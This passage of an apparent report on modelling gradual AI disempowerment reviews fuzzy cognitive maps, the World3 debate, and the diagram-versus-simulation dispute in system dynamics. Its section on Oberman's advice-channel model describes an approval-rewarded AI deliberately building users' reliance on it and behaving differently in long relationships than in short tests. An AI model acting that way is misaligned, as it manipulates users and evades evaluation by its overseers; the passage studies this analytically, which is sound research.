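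The analyst then turns words into numbers, and there is no standard way to do it. Knight and colleagues use 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 for weak, medium and strong in one example, and cite a study that used 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. When two paths compete, the choice of scale can change the result even if the participants' answers stay the same. Suppose a group thinks that substitution provokes strong opposition, which has a weak effect on policy, and that substitution has a medium effect on lobbying, which has a medium effect on policy. Leaving the squashing aside, the strength of a path is the product of its weights. On the 0.3 scale, the opposition path has a strength of 0.24 and the lobbying path 0.25, so they are nearly equal. On the 0.2 scale, the strengths are 0.14 and 0.25, so the lobbying path is clearly stronger.

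Because the weights are so rough, Knight and colleagues hold that only the order of the variables at the fixed point is meaningful, not their exact values. But even the order can depend on the function used. When they ran one map of three concepts with a linear function, a step function and two versions of the logistic function, they got four different orders.

### Merging several people's maps

An analyst can combine maps from many people, even if they chose different variables. Adigun, Panda and Kosko (2026), in *Combining Relevant Expert Knowledge Using Mixtures of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, describe the usual procedure:

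1. List every variable that appears in any of the maps.
2. Add the missing variables to each map, with a weight of zero on all their arrows.
3. Decide how much each person's map should count, with shares that add up to 1.
4. For each arrow, take the weighted average.

Merging fuzzy cognitive maps always produces another fuzzy cognitive map, whereas merging two Bayesian networks can create a loop, which Bayesian networks do not allow. Osoba and Kosko add that as more experts contribute, the merged map tends towards the average map of the whole expert population, if the contributors are close to a random sample. However, organisers rarely invite experts at random, and the average of a population's beliefs can still be wrong.

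Counting a missing arrow as zero also distorts the average. If one person gives the arrow from substitution to influence a weight of −0.6 and another never thought of it, the average is −0.3, although nobody believes the effect is that weak. Disagreement about a sign is worse. A tax official may expect protective policy to reduce substitution, with a weight of −0.5, while an employer may expect it to increase substitution by making staff more expensive, with a weight of +0.5. The average is zero, which removes the arrow and breaks the loop, leaving a merged map without feedback that neither of them believes in. With tanh and memory, the official's map can settle in either of two opposite states, while the employer's map never settles, because the changed sign turns the loop into a balancing one whose values keep swinging up and down.

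Merging maps can also add outcomes. When Panda and colleagues combined two maps of the same essay, the merged map had cycles that neither original had. In a dispute like the one over gradual disempowerment, it is safer to run each person's map separately and use the merged map only where people already agree on the signs of the causal links.

Adigun and colleagues instead propose weighting each expert according to the question. An expert gets more weight if the outcome of a map derived from theirs differs more from that of the combined map, because they argue that an answer everyone shares adds little. They tested this on seven artificial experts, made by randomly deleting or reversing links in a map of stroke risk and adding random weights. In one test, the expert who began with half of the total weight ended with between 8 and 13 per cent. The method could help a committee notice an unusual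 view that an average would hide. It would equally favour someone who had misunderstood the plus and minus signs, and the test could not reveal this because it treated all seven experts as equally credible.

### Foresight and AI

Jetter and Kok (2014), in *Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for futures studies*, argue that the method suits work on the future very well because it combines qualitative and quantitative approaches, draws on many kinds of sources, handles interactions among several variables and brings out people's unstated assumptions. They also observe that futures researchers have been slow to adopt it. In an early application, the conceptual paper *Development of fuzzy cognitive map (FCM)‐based scenarios*, Amer, Jetter and Daim (2011) develop scenarios for wind energy and link them to technology roadmaps, which are plans for what technologies to develop and when.

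Osoba and Kosko built a fuzzy cognitive map of relations between the United States and China from the political scientist Graham Allison's account of how a rising power and an established one drift into war. Nearly 80 per cent of the map's starting scenarios ended in something like war. This figure counts each possible scenario once, as if all were equally likely, so it is the share of scenarios that lead to conflict under Allison's assumptions, not the probability of war.

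Panda and colleagues (2026) mapped AI's social effects without participants. They used language models to draw the map from a newspaper essay about ChatGPT by Kissinger and colleagues. The program first listed the nouns in the text, then kept those that could rise or fall and had causal links. It then looked for verbs connecting pairs of these nouns and quoted the text as evidence for each arrow. Panda and colleagues report that without such guidance, language models often confuse positive and negative links.

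The resulting map has 15 variables and ends in a four-step cycle. In the first step, people use generative AI widely and knowledge grows. In the second, leaders govern more ethically, though risks appear. In the third, people trust an AI they do not understand and misinformation spreads, while education and science benefit. In the fourth, people use AI widely again, but without ethical leadership. Panda and colleagues interpret this cycle as a prediction that generative AI will grow in waves.

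That interpretation needs more support, because a map whose variables are only on or off can cycle merely because the computer updates them all at once. If two variables raise each other and only one starts on, they will swap states at every step forever, although nothing about their relationship implies waves. Running the 15-variable map again with memory would show whether its cycle is of this kind. Panda and colleagues also compared a model's map with one that people had drawn from a short text about AI errors, and found that both ended in the same cycle. This suggests that the program can extract claims from a text, at least for a simple passage, but it doesn't show whether the essay is right about AI.

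Makarenya (2026) reviews publications on the method and is more confident, recommending it for forecasting social and economic systems. The three-variable example is a reason for caution. Experts can improve the weights, but expertise about AI won't help an analyst decide whether to use tanh with memory.

### What the weights add

Assigning weights makes a group compare causes. Participants must decide whether opposition or lobbying matters more, not just agree that both affect policy, and someone in the room may know the answer. The calculation can also reveal a consequence that nobody noticed in the drawing, such as the reversal of substitution after step 3. Even if the group discards the final number, it can discuss whether the sequence of changes that led to it is plausible.

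Some results do not depend on the formula. In all four versions of the example, holding protective policy at a higher level leads to less substitution and more influence. The signs of the arrows already imply this, since the path from policy to influence has two minus signs. The calculation is worth doing when paths have opposing effects. In those cases, an analyst should run several formulas and several scales for the weights, and report which conclusions hold under all of them.

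Steps present a harder problem, because they are not units of time. Knight and colleagues point out that groups don't define time when they build such a map, so the order of events before the final result is very hard to interpret. In the usual formula, every arrow acts in one step. Lobbyists may change a bill within weeks, and a generation that has lost its economic position may take decades to lose its political influence, yet both effects would take one step. In the nine-variable map, whether public opposition comes too late depends entirely on such differences.

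Some modellers add time lags to particular arrows, or insert extra variables so that a slow effect takes more steps. A lag of ten steps is meaningful only if each step represents a fixed period, and the weights must then describe how much changes in that period. The modeller therefore needs rates and quantities in real units, which cannot be obtained from words such as "weak" and "strong".

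## The World3 model and the dispute over it

World3 is a computer model of the world's population and economy that a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built in the early 1970s. It treats a whole society as a set of feedback loops and, unlike fuzzy cognitive maps, has stocks and flows that change at stated rates per year. The team published the results in *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which has sold about 10 million copies. Economists attacked the book at once, and researchers have compared the model with events ever since. World3 is the main precedent for modelling structural AI risk in this way because no other feedback model of a whole society has such a long public record.

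### From World2 to World3

Forrester had applied system dynamics to companies and then to cities. In 1970 he attended a meeting of the Club of Rome, a private group worried about global problems, and sketched a model of the world on the flight home, according to American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012). That sketch became World2, which Forrester published in his book *World Dynamics*. His former student Dennis Meadows then led a team of 17, which divided World2 into more detailed sectors. The result was World3, which has five:

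- **Population** grows through births and shrinks through deaths.
- **Industrial capital**, meaning factories and machines, grows through investment and wears out.
- **Agriculture** produces food from land, which farmers extend and erosion and cities reduce.
- **Non-renewable resources** can only fall.
- **Pollution** builds up from industry and farming, and takes effect after a delay.

World3 has about 150 equations. Only 12 calculate stocks and 21 calculate flows, and these have to balance. Population, for example, can change only through births and deaths. The other equations, more than a hundred, describe how one quantity influences another, and they can take almost any form. Life expectancy, for instance, depends on health services, nutrition, pollution and crowding. If the modeller adds the four effects, a complete loss of health services removes one contribution, but if the modeller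 multiplies them, it reduces life expectancy to zero. The World3 team multiplied them but kept the result between 20 and 80 years. The model also has more than 400 constants and starting values, none of which can be derived from mathematics alone.

### How the loops produce overshoot and collapse

Two reinforcing loops drive growth in World3, and several balancing loops limit it. The table shows the most important ones.

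| Loop | Type | How it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Births | Reinforcing | More people have more children, who later have children of their own |
| Investment | Reinforcing | More capital produces more output, some of which becomes new capital |
| Resources | Balancing | More output uses up resources, extraction needs more capital, and less is left to invest |
| Food | Balancing | More people share the food, each gets less, and deaths rise |
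| Pollution | Balancing | More people and industry pollute more, and pollution later shortens lives |

A balancing loop can bring growth to a gentle stop if it acts in time, but in World3 it acts late. In the standard settings, pollution takes 20 years to have its effect, and population keeps growing after industry has peaked. The system therefore goes past the level it can sustain, which the team called overshoot.

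The collapse happens when the investment loop runs in reverse. Suppose a country has 100 units of industrial capital, and 5 wear out each year. While it invests 10 units a year, its capital grows. As the best ores and oil fields run out, extraction takes more capital, and eventually only 4 units a year are left for investment. Capital then shrinks, output falls and less is left to invest the next year. Farming and health services also lose investment, so food runs short and the death rate rises.

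### What the 1972 scenarios claimed

The team ran World3 from 1900 to 2100 under 12 sets of assumptions. In the "standard run", which continued historical relationships, resource depletion ended growth and caused a collapse in the twenty-first century. When the team doubled the resources, industrial output grew further and the resulting pollution caused the collapse instead. Better technology delayed the decline, but only runs that also included deliberate limits on population and industrial output avoided it.

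The central claim of *The Limits to Growth* was that if growth continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, and the most probable result would be a sudden decline in population and industry. The team presented its graphs as general patterns of behaviour, not forecasts. The book did not predict that resources would run out by 1990, though this is often claimed. *Update to Limits to Growth* (Branderhorst, 2020) notes that even the United Nations Environment Programme repeated the claim in 2002.

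However, the book also invited a stronger reading by stating that without major change, growth would "certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". *Modelling Complexity for Policy* (2013) concludes that the model's purpose was to illustrate and explore, but that its makers presented it and critics judged it as if it were predictive.

The way the book was published made the dispute worse. *Limits to Growth Revisited* (Hecox, 1976) describes how a public relations firm prepared the launch, while the full technical description appeared only two and a half years later. A few groups of critics saw drafts, but most readers had to accept or reject the conclusions without seeing the equations. Forrester's *World Dynamics*, whose structure and conclusions were essentially the same, had appeared without such a campaign and attracted little public attention.

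### Measurement without data

The economist William Nordhaus attacked World2 in a 1973 paper, describing it in the title as "measurements without data". He wrote that Forrester had drawn none of its variables or relationships from data or empirical studies. The paper was aimed at Forrester's book, but Ugo Bardi, a chemist who defends *The Limits to Growth*, thinks it was clearly an attack on *Limits* too.

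According to Branderhorst's summary, Forrester, Low and Mass (1974) replied in *The debate on World dynamics* that Nordhaus had examined equations in isolation and ignored the feedback between them. They also said that historical data had helped to set the model's numerical values, even though nobody had estimated the equations statistically. This answers the literal charge that the model used no data, but not the more important question of how far each number could be wrong. The World3 team published no statistical analysis of World3's errors either.

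A group at the University of Sussex wrote the longest critique, *Models of Doom* (1973), which was longer than the book it criticised. The group thought World3 underestimated people's ability to solve environmental problems. Branderhorst replies that the group also judged World3 by the standards of linear models, in which effects are proportional to causes, and that these standards do not suit a feedback model. This reply does not address the group's doubts about how World3 treats technology.

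Other critics questioned individual assumptions. World3 makes birth rates depend largely on economic conditions. The economist Mahbub ul Haq pointed out in 1972 that fertility was already falling in 56 of the 66 countries with accurate data. Some critics thought that vigorous family-planning programmes could reduce it even in poor countries. Others objected that World3 had only one kind of resource, combining coal, iron and diamonds, and one kind of pollution, combining pesticides and nuclear waste.

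In 1976 Vermeulen and de Jongh found that small changes to some of World3's parameters changed its results considerably. Graham Turner, an Australian researcher, later repeated such changes and found that they did not prevent overshoot and collapse. Both findings can be true, because a change of a few per cent could move the collapse by decades without preventing it. In that case the model would be unsuitable for dating the collapse. Turner's result is limited to changes in the parameters, because he kept the structure of the equations.

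### What continuing technical progress changes

Nordhaus (1992) returned to the subject in *Lethal Model 2* when the World3 team published a sequel. His main objection was that the model allowed for one-off improvements but no continuing technical progress. Under exponential growth, a single improvement, however large, only postpones the limit. If the use of a resource grows by 3 per cent a year, for example, doubling the stock adds at most about 23 years.

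To show what continuing progress would do, Nordhaus built a much simpler growth model. In it, the yearly growth of output per person is:

g = h / (1 − δ) − [1 − ω / (1 − δ)] × n − [λ / (1 − δ)] × μ

Here h is the rate of technical progress, n is population growth and μ is the share of the remaining resources that people use each year. ω, λ and δ are the shares of output that go to labour, resources and capital, which Nordhaus set at 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2. The second term is the drag from crowding more people onto the same land, and the third is the drag from shrinking resources.

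Population growth of 1 per cent and resource use of 0.5 per cent together reduce growth in output per person by about 0.31 percentage points a year. Without technical progress, output per person would fall by about 27 per cent in a century. With progress of 1 per cent a year, it would grow to about two and a half times its original level. Progress of 0.25 per cent a year would be enough to keep it constant. Nordhaus put the historical rate in developed countries at 1 to 2 per cent, well above that threshold, so on these assumptions output per person would keep growing.

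Robert Boyd had made a similar point in 1972 by changing World2 itself. He added technology as a variable, with the effects an optimist would expect, and the collapse disappeared. His test showed that World2 could not settle the argument, because each side could put its own assumptions into the model and get the outcome it expected.

Nordhaus's simple model leaves out pollution and the delays that cause overshoot, and it assumes that labour and capital can readily replace scarce resources. He accepted that, without suitable technical progress, an economy that could not replace a resource or enough land would decline. Pollution that builds up to a catastrophic threshold would be just as dangerous, and only technology that reduced pollution would help. He concluded that the dispute was about facts, such as how easily one input can replace another, and that theory alone could not resolve it.

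Defenders of World3 reply that some of its scenarios assumed faster technological progress than history supports. In the 2004 version, one such scenario avoids collapse but still ends in decline, because the technology becomes too expensive. This result is a serious objection to the idea that innovation costs nothing, but it depends on the team's estimate of those costs.

### Comparing World3 with events

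Turner published comparisons of World3 with real data in 2008, 2012 and 2014. Of the three 1972 scenarios he used, the standard run, also known as "business as usual", matched the data best. Herrington extended this work in *Update to limits to growth* (2021), which grew out of her 2020 thesis, written under the name Branderhorst. She compared data on ten variables with four scenarios from the 2004 version of the model.

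The thesis used two tests. One compared each variable's latest figure and rate of change with the scenario's. The other measured the average gap between the two over the whole period, as a share of the variable's typical size. A scenario passed if its figures were within 20 per cent and its rate of change within 50 per cent, with slight leniency in one case. The table shows how often each scenario was the closest match. The counts add up to more than ten because scenarios could tie.

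| Scenario | What happens in it | Times it matched best |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Resource depletion causes a collapse | 4 |
| Business as usual with twice the resources | Pollution causes a collapse | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | Rising costs cause a decline, but no collapse | 7 |
| Stabilised world | Changed priorities keep welfare high | 3 |
| None close enough | | 2 |

The thesis calls the overall agreement a testament to World3's accuracy. It also reports that several of the scenarios diverge significantly only after 2020, which severely limits what the agreement can prove. Until then, a path to collapse and a path to lasting prosperity looked much the same, so data that match one will roughly match the other. A simple extrapolation of existing trends might have matched the data as well. To show that the feedback loops make World3 more accurate, a researcher would have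 to compare its errors with those of such an extrapolation.

The model did worse on rates of change, which are more informative because a turning point shows up in them first. The death rate was already rising in all four scenarios, but the actual death rate was not. Food per person was higher than in any scenario, and its rate of change also failed the test in all four. These mismatches do not rule out a later decline, but they count against the claim that events were following the model closely up to the point where the paths diverge.

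In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) adjusted 35 of World3's parameters to fit the model more closely to eight sets of data. Their program repeatedly tried many values for each parameter and kept those that reduced the overall gap between the model and the data. The gap fell by 18 per cent, from 0.332 in the business-as-usual scenario to 0.272. The recalibrated model still showed a collapse between 2024 and 2030, caused by resource depletion.

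Some of the new values are hard to believe. The share of working-age people in the labour force rose from 0.75 to 1.02, although it cannot exceed 1. The time needed to develop urban and industrial land fell from ten years to about six months, while the delay before pollution takes effect rose from 20 years to more than 110. The model's fit to human welfare also became worse. With so many adjustable numbers, a program can find a combination that fits the past without describing how the world works.

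The choice of data also affects the result. Herrington's closest matches were the doubled-resources and comprehensive-technology scenarios, whereas Nebel and colleagues found business as usual slightly closer than doubled resources. Pollution and resources, which cause the model's collapses, are the hardest to measure. Nebel and colleagues used carbon dioxide concentration as a proxy for all pollution and fossil fuel consumption as a proxy for all resources.

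They warn that the timing of the peak is unreliable and that the model's relationships hold only while growth continues, since people would reorganise society in a collapse. A later blog post, *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, notes that the recalibrated curve implied a slump in industry by 2025, but world vehicle production did not follow it. Vehicles are only one industry, so this is weak evidence against the model. But if World3's defenders do not count a missed date against it, they need to say in advance what evidence would count.

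### Lessons for modelling AI

The comparisons with data suggest a problem for anyone who wants to test gradual disempowerment. In the simplified model of Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise before they collapse. An optimist also expects rising wages, so wage data would fit both views for years. Researchers should therefore look for measures on which the two views differ early. The share of public revenue from taxes on work might be one, because it could fall while wages were still growing.

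Reporting Nordhaus's break-even rate is a better way to handle a disputed parameter than choosing one value. Suppose AI takes over 5 per cent of people's existing tasks each year, and the rate at which new tasks for people appear is disputed. The total amount of work for people grows if that rate is above 5 per cent and shrinks if it is below. Reporting this threshold lets readers see which fact they need to find out, whereas assuming a rate of 3 per cent builds the decline into the model.

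The dispute over technology also bears on how models treat adaptation. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015) adjusted World3 to data from 1995 to 2012 in *Understanding Global Systems Today*. According to Branderhorst, they found that society had invested more in cleaning up pollution, growing food and providing services than the doubled-resources scenario assumed. People had responded to some of the pressures in the model. For AI, the equivalent responses include new unions, court rulings and limits on lobbying, and a model that leaves them out will tend to make decline look inevitable. Assuming that they succeed would be as arbitrary as adding technology to World2 on an optimist's assumptions, so each response needs its own cost, delay and evidence.

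World3 averages food per person across the whole world, so it cannot represent a famine in one region alongside a surplus in another. A single variable for people's political influence would have the same defect. Nebel and colleagues describe a newer model, Earth4All, that adds regions and a measure of social tension, but each added region requires more estimates.

World3 influenced people despite its weak predictions. Forrester told a committee of the US Congress in the 1970s that less investment in industry and food production would slow population growth. Cutting that investment because of an untested model would have been drastic, and Allen (1975), in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, concluded that Forrester and Meadows overstated the model's suitability as a guide to policy. Its more lasting value was that the researchers wrote down their assumptions, so critics could attack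 particular ones. In an interview printed in *Debate sobre el crecimiento*, Nordhaus himself credited the MIT researchers with trying to make explicit and quantitative what people had grasped only as an impression. Anyone who publishes a model of AI's effects on society should release the equations, the data and the conditions under which it would be wrong on the same day as the conclusions.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

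Most of World3's stocks are physical. Burned oil is gone, and nobody can farm more land than exists. These facts hold whatever people believe, and critics rarely disputed this part of the model. Parts of the AI economy have a similar basis. A modeller could measure the supply of chips, electricity and people trained to do a job, and check the totals.

People's influence over the economy, culture and the state has no agreed unit. If a parliament loses authority to a company, it is unclear whether the company gains the same amount or some influence disappears. Votes, income and the power to strike are measurable, but adding them together requires judging how many votes a strike is worth. Nobody can write an equation for influence that has to balance in the way that births minus deaths must equal the change in a population without migration.

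World3's units caused problems even for material goods. The 1992 sequel recommended industrial output of $350 per person, which it described as roughly South Korea's level and enough to provide the comforts of Europe. Nordhaus put South Korea's actual output per person at $7,190. Dennis Meadows explained that the $350 referred to consumer goods in 1968 dollars, but Nordhaus calculated that it was still about eleven times too low. Economists could find this mistake because they had national accounts, but no such accounts exist for cultural influence.

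The equations that caused the most difficulty in World3 were the hundred or more that describe influences, such as how crowding affects life expectancy. A model of gradual disempowerment would consist almost entirely of such equations. American Scientist contrasts World3 with climate models, which rest on well-understood physics, decades of measurements and the work of several hundred researchers. A disempowerment model would start with less physical structure than World3 and much less data than a climate model.

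The mechanisms also differ. In World3, growth stops because it reaches a physical limit, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe the loss of a limit, the need for people. Running out of oil harms everyone who uses it, which gives them a reason to look for substitutes. The owners of AI might not be harmed in a comparable way when other people lose influence.

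## What a diagram cannot show without numbers

Two people can agree on every arrow in a causal loop diagram and still expect opposite outcomes, because the diagram does not show how strong or fast each influence is. System dynamicists have argued since the early 1980s about whether diagrams without numbers are useful or misleading. This matters for structural AI risk because most maps of that risk have no numbers.

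### Signs that mislead

The oldest complaint is about the plus and minus signs. The usual way of reading them fails wherever a flow fills or drains a stock, a point Richardson made in 1976, republished in 1986 and returned to in *Problems in Causal Loop Diagrams Revisited* (1997).

His example is a disease from which nobody recovers. The diagram has a plus arrow from the infection rate (new cases per week) to the number of sick people. Late in the epidemic, the infection rate falls because few people are left to infect, but the number of sick people keeps rising until the last infection. Someone who takes the plus sign to mean that the two quantities move together would wrongly expect both to fall.

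Richardson accepts that comparing the effect with what would otherwise have happened avoids the mistake, but thinks this hides the real problem, which is that readers need to know which variables are stocks. Every loop in a complete model contains at least one stock, so every loop has at least one arrow that is easy to misread. He prefers to draw boxes around the obvious stocks or to show stocks and flows in full.

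In the nine-variable map of gradual disempowerment, AI owners' wealth is a stock, and the arrow to it from AI substitution has a plus sign. If a new law cut substitution by a tenth, the owners' wealth would still grow, only more slowly, as long as they earned more than they spent. They could then spend more on lobbying each year, though a reader who saw only the plus sign might expect both their wealth and their lobbying to shrink.

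### How well people judge accumulation

Linda Booth Sweeney and John Sterman tested whether people can work out such effects in their heads. In experiments published in 2000, they gave MIT graduate students graphs of water flowing into and out of a bathtub and asked them to sketch how much water the tub held over time. Another task used cash instead of water. Many students made mistakes, although they had studied far more mathematics than most people. A typical error is to draw the water level falling as soon as the tap slows.

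Other researchers have varied the tasks and tested students of business, engineering, medicine, biology and the humanities, with broadly similar results. They disagree about whether people do poorly because they lack practice in thinking about systems, misread the graphs or find the situations unfamiliar. The skill can probably be taught. Some American teachers who had introduced system dynamics in their schools reported that their pupils did reasonably well on the bathtub and cash tasks.

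The participants in the experiments had one stock to follow and exact figures for both flows. Workshop participants who try to predict the future from the nine-variable map have several stocks, four loops and no figures. The experiments tested graphs, not causal maps, so they are indirect evidence, but people seem unlikely to do better on the harder task.

### One diagram and opposite outcomes

A small model shows how much the outcome can depend on strengths that a diagram leaves out. Let L be the share of people's influence that they have lost, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). The model is:

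dL/dt = aL(1 − L) − bL

The left side is the change in L per year. The first term on the right is new losses. It grows with L because people who have lost influence are less able to defend what remains, and it shrinks as less remains to be lost. The second term is recovery. Each year, people win back a fixed fraction b of what they have lost. Epidemiologists use the same equation for diseases that people can catch again, with L as the share of people infected.

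The diagram of this model has three loops. In the reinforcing loop, losses lead to further losses. In one balancing loop, losses leave less to lose, and in the other, they trigger recovery.

The numbers here are invented. Suppose that b is 0.15 and that people have lost a fifth of their influence, so L is 0.2. If a is 0.10, new losses are 0.10 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.016 a year, and recovery is 0.15 × 0.2, or 0.030. L falls towards zero, as it would from any starting point. If a is 0.30, new losses are 0.048 a year, which exceeds recovery, so L rises until it settles at one half. The diagram has the same variables, arrows and signs in both cases.

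The difference comes from loop dominance. The reinforcing loop dominates while a(1 − L) is larger than b. When a is 0.10, it never dominates, because b is larger from the start. When a is 0.30, it dominates until L reaches one half, and then the balancing loops take over. As L rises from 0.2 to 0.4 in this second case, recovery doubles from 0.03 to 0.06 a year, so people could see their efforts to regain influence succeed increasingly often while they were losing ground overall.

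The third case adds one minus arrow to the diagram, from influence lost to the strength of recovery, which creates a second reinforcing loop. Recovery may become harder as people lose influence, as in a disempowerment spiral, because it needs both citizens who can organise and institutions that will respond. If each weakens in proportion to L, the fraction of lost influence that people win back each year falls from 0.15 to 0.15(1 − L)².

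With a at 0.10, new losses and recovery now balance when L is one third, but this balance is unstable, which makes one third a tipping point. If L starts below it, recovery is stronger and L returns to zero, while if L starts above it, new losses are stronger and L rises to 1. The table shows all three cases, each with one start just below one third and one just above.

| Case | L at the start | After 20 years | After 40 years | After 100 years |
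|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.10, steady recovery | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| a = 0.10, steady recovery | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| a = 0.30, steady recovery | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| a = 0.30, steady recovery | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| a = 0.10, weakening recovery | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| a = 0.10, weakening recovery | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

L changes very slowly close to the tipping point. A country that starts at 0.34 would lose less than one more percentage point in the first 20 years and would take about 90 years to lose half of its people's influence. Two decades of almost level data would look reassuring, although the country was already on the way to losing all of that influence.

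Even the extra arrow does not guarantee a tipping point. If only one of the two conditions for recovery weakens, the fraction won back is 0.15(1 − L), without the square. The arrow and its sign stay the same, but the equation simplifies to L(1 − L)(a − 0.15). With a at 0.10, L then falls to zero from any start below 1. Whether people can be trapped depends on how steeply recovery weakens as L rises, which the arrow's sign does not show.

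### The case for leaving the numbers out

After more than 30 years of building numerical models, Geoff Coyle questioned how much they add. In *Qualitative Modelling in System Dynamics* (1999), he argued that numbers for "soft" variables such as satisfaction or prestige can be so uncertain that the model's results are illusory. He was as concerned about the equations as about the data. Suppose that customers' satisfaction, quality and price each halve a firm's orders. A modeller who multiplies the three effects gets an eighth of the usual orders. If customers respond only to the worst factor, the firm gets half its usual orders, four times as many. Coyle had seen models that multiplied as many as ten such factors.

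Coyle's longest example is a 1977 simulation of the collapse of the Classic Maya civilisation. In the archaeological theory behind it, rulers whose prestige was under threat built more monuments, which took workers away from farming. Food ran short, more people died, and the rulers built still more monuments. The modellers needed a number for the period over which the rulers averaged their building, and chose 75 years, for which Coyle found "not a shred of evidence". In the simulation, about 3 million people die within ten years and the Maya become extinct, but millions of their descendants live in Guatemala today.

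Coyle thought the diagram had already provided the useful result, by showing that the theory could account for a collapse. He also gave an example in which a diagram seemed enough to act on. Elderly patients with mild psychiatric disorders moved back and forth between home and hospital, and the doctors did not know how many were waiting. Nobody could have determined the shapes of four of the relationships. The diagram still showed doctors, relatives and administrators that they were part of one system, and it led to the idea of a committee that would review waiting lists and lengths of stay every few months. Coyle reported no results for this proposal, so the example shows only that a diagram can lead to a sensible idea.

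Coyle's most awkward question was about the scale. One of his diagrams included a company's ability to carry out its emergency plans, which a modeller might score from 0 to 1. He asked whether a score of 0.5 means the company can carry out half of the plans, or all of them halfway. Similarly, an L of one half could mean that half the population has lost all its influence, or that everyone has lost half of theirs. The equation gives the same result for both, although the first might end in revolt while the second might pass unnoticed.

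Wolstenholme (1998), in *Qualitative v. Quantitative Modelling*, argued that the need for numbers depends on the purpose of the analysis and on the audience. Many senior managers will never learn to build simulations, and analysts find it hard to pass on what they learn from them. He called simulation "model-supported speculation" because the data are often missing. In his own projects, he drew a map with managers, simulated it to check their ideas, and then reduced the simulation to a simple archetype that others could understand.

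Wolstenholme also reported a criticism that is hard to dismiss: people become good at drawing causal maps only after building many numerical models. If so, Coyle's success with diagrams may owe a lot to his decades of simulation, and beginners in a workshop should not expect the same success.

### Homer and Oliva's reply

Homer and Oliva (2001), in *Maps and models in system dynamics*, replied to Coyle that simulation nearly always adds value, even when the data and soft variables are very uncertain. People can test a simulation by comparing the behaviour it produces with events, whereas they can rarely draw reliable conclusions about behaviour from a map. If the uncertainty is too great for a firm conclusion, the simulation can still show which facts would be needed to reach one. Homer and Oliva recommended simulation whenever the stakes are high and time and money allow.

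The Maya model supports their side better than Coyle allowed. Because it had equations, readers could see that the simulated Maya died out, though the real Maya survived, so the theory, the numbers or both were wrong. The diagram alone would have left the theory looking plausible. The Systems Thinker's *Modeling "Soft" Variables* adds that leaving out a soft variable is also an error. Leaving employee morale out of a company model amounts to assuming that morale has no influence on productivity, which is a more extreme claim than any rough estimate.

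The small model supports part of each position. Its numbers are invented, so it forecasts nothing, as Coyle would expect. But working through it shows that the steepness of the recovery curve determines whether losses can become permanent, the kind of missing fact Homer and Oliva had in mind.

The two sides were closer than their exchange suggests. Coyle never claimed that people could work out behaviour from a complex diagram, so the bathtub experiments do not refute him. In *Rejoinder to Homer and Oliva*, Coyle (2001) wrote that they largely agreed and differed mainly over how much numbers add to the diagram. Pluchinotta, Zhou and Zimmermann (2024), in *Dealing with soft variables and data scarcity*, treat this as a practical question and suggest choosing a method for quantifying soft variables based on how much data exist and how closely stakeholders are involved. Clancy and Zaini still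 describe significant tension over whether diagrams without numbers count as system dynamics.

Homer later proposed a compromise in *Models, Maps, and Levels of Evidence*, a post on the System Dynamics Society's blog. He suggested grading each piece of work the way medical researchers grade theirs. An A requires good evidence for the causal links, a good match with historical records, and a model that people can test. A map can get at most a B because nobody can formally test its behaviour. A simulation with poor evidence may be no more reliable than a good map.

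By this standard, no simulation of gradual disempowerment can get an A yet. The process has not run its course anywhere, so there are no records for a simulation to match. The best simulation and the best map would both get a B, and the choice between them depends on what the user wants to know.

### A model of growing reliance on AI advice

Several researchers have put parts of the disempowerment argument into equations. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models one person and an AI system that can only give advice. Someone who gets good driving directions may stop checking them, and after a year may be unable to find the route alone, so such a system may be less safe than the person's freedom to ignore it suggests.

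The model tracks reliance, the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice:

next reliance = (1 − δ) × reliance + η × (1 − reliance)

Here η is how much a message builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades when messages stop building it. If η is 0.01 and reliance does not fade, a person who starts with none follows the advice 63 per cent of the time after 100 such messages.

Oberman then asks when an AI system rewarded for users' approval would do best by building their reliance on it. In the model, people who rely on the system question it less and rate it higher. A message that builds reliance is slightly less useful, so it gets less approval now, but it raises approval later. Whether building reliance is the better strategy depends on the weight given to later approval and on how long the relationship lasts.

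In Oberman's example, a reliance-building message lowers immediate approval by 0.1, and full reliance would add 1 to the approval of every later message. Approval in each round counts for 95 per cent as much as in the round before. Building reliance never raises the weighted total if the system's memory is wiped every 15 rounds, but it does if the memory is wiped every 16. The same system could therefore pass a test made of short conversations and behave differently in a long relationship.

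These values are illustrative, and Oberman calls the reliance formula "deliberately a caricature", so the exact switch at 16 rounds means little outside the example. If full reliance added only 0.5 to approval, building it would not be worthwhile in a relationship of any length. The theorem behind the example gives a conditional result that holds for a range of values. Companies could check whether its conditions apply by measuring how reliance grows, how fast it fades and how it affects ratings. All three are much easier to measure than a society's lost influence.

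In the model, a limit on reliance that the conversation cannot change caps how much more control the person can lose, and regular memory wipes can remove the system's incentive to build reliance. Neither undoes the effects of advice already followed. Oberman cautions that the people in any institution that set such a limit would use AI themselves, so the guarantee covers one relationship and not a whole society. The formula leaves out the loss of skill through disuse, which would continue even if the system had no incentive to build reliance.

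### Models of lost skill

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models that loss of skill with two equations, one for people's capability and one for how much they delegate to AI. In the model, people learn by doing tasks themselves and forget when they delegate. They delegate more when the AI outperforms them and when others delegate. Beginners learn slowly because the rate of learning is assumed to depend on existing skill. As in the third case of the small model, recovery weakens as the loss grows, and the result is two stable states, one with full skill and one with almost none.

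Park and colleagues estimated the rate of forgetting from four earlier studies:

| Group | Finding used | Estimated forgetting rate |
|---|---|---|
| Students using GPT-4 | Exam scores 17 per cent below those of students without it, after four sessions | 0.047 per session |
| Doctors using AI in colonoscopies | Detection of growths 21 per cent lower without AI, after 12 weeks | 0.02 per week |
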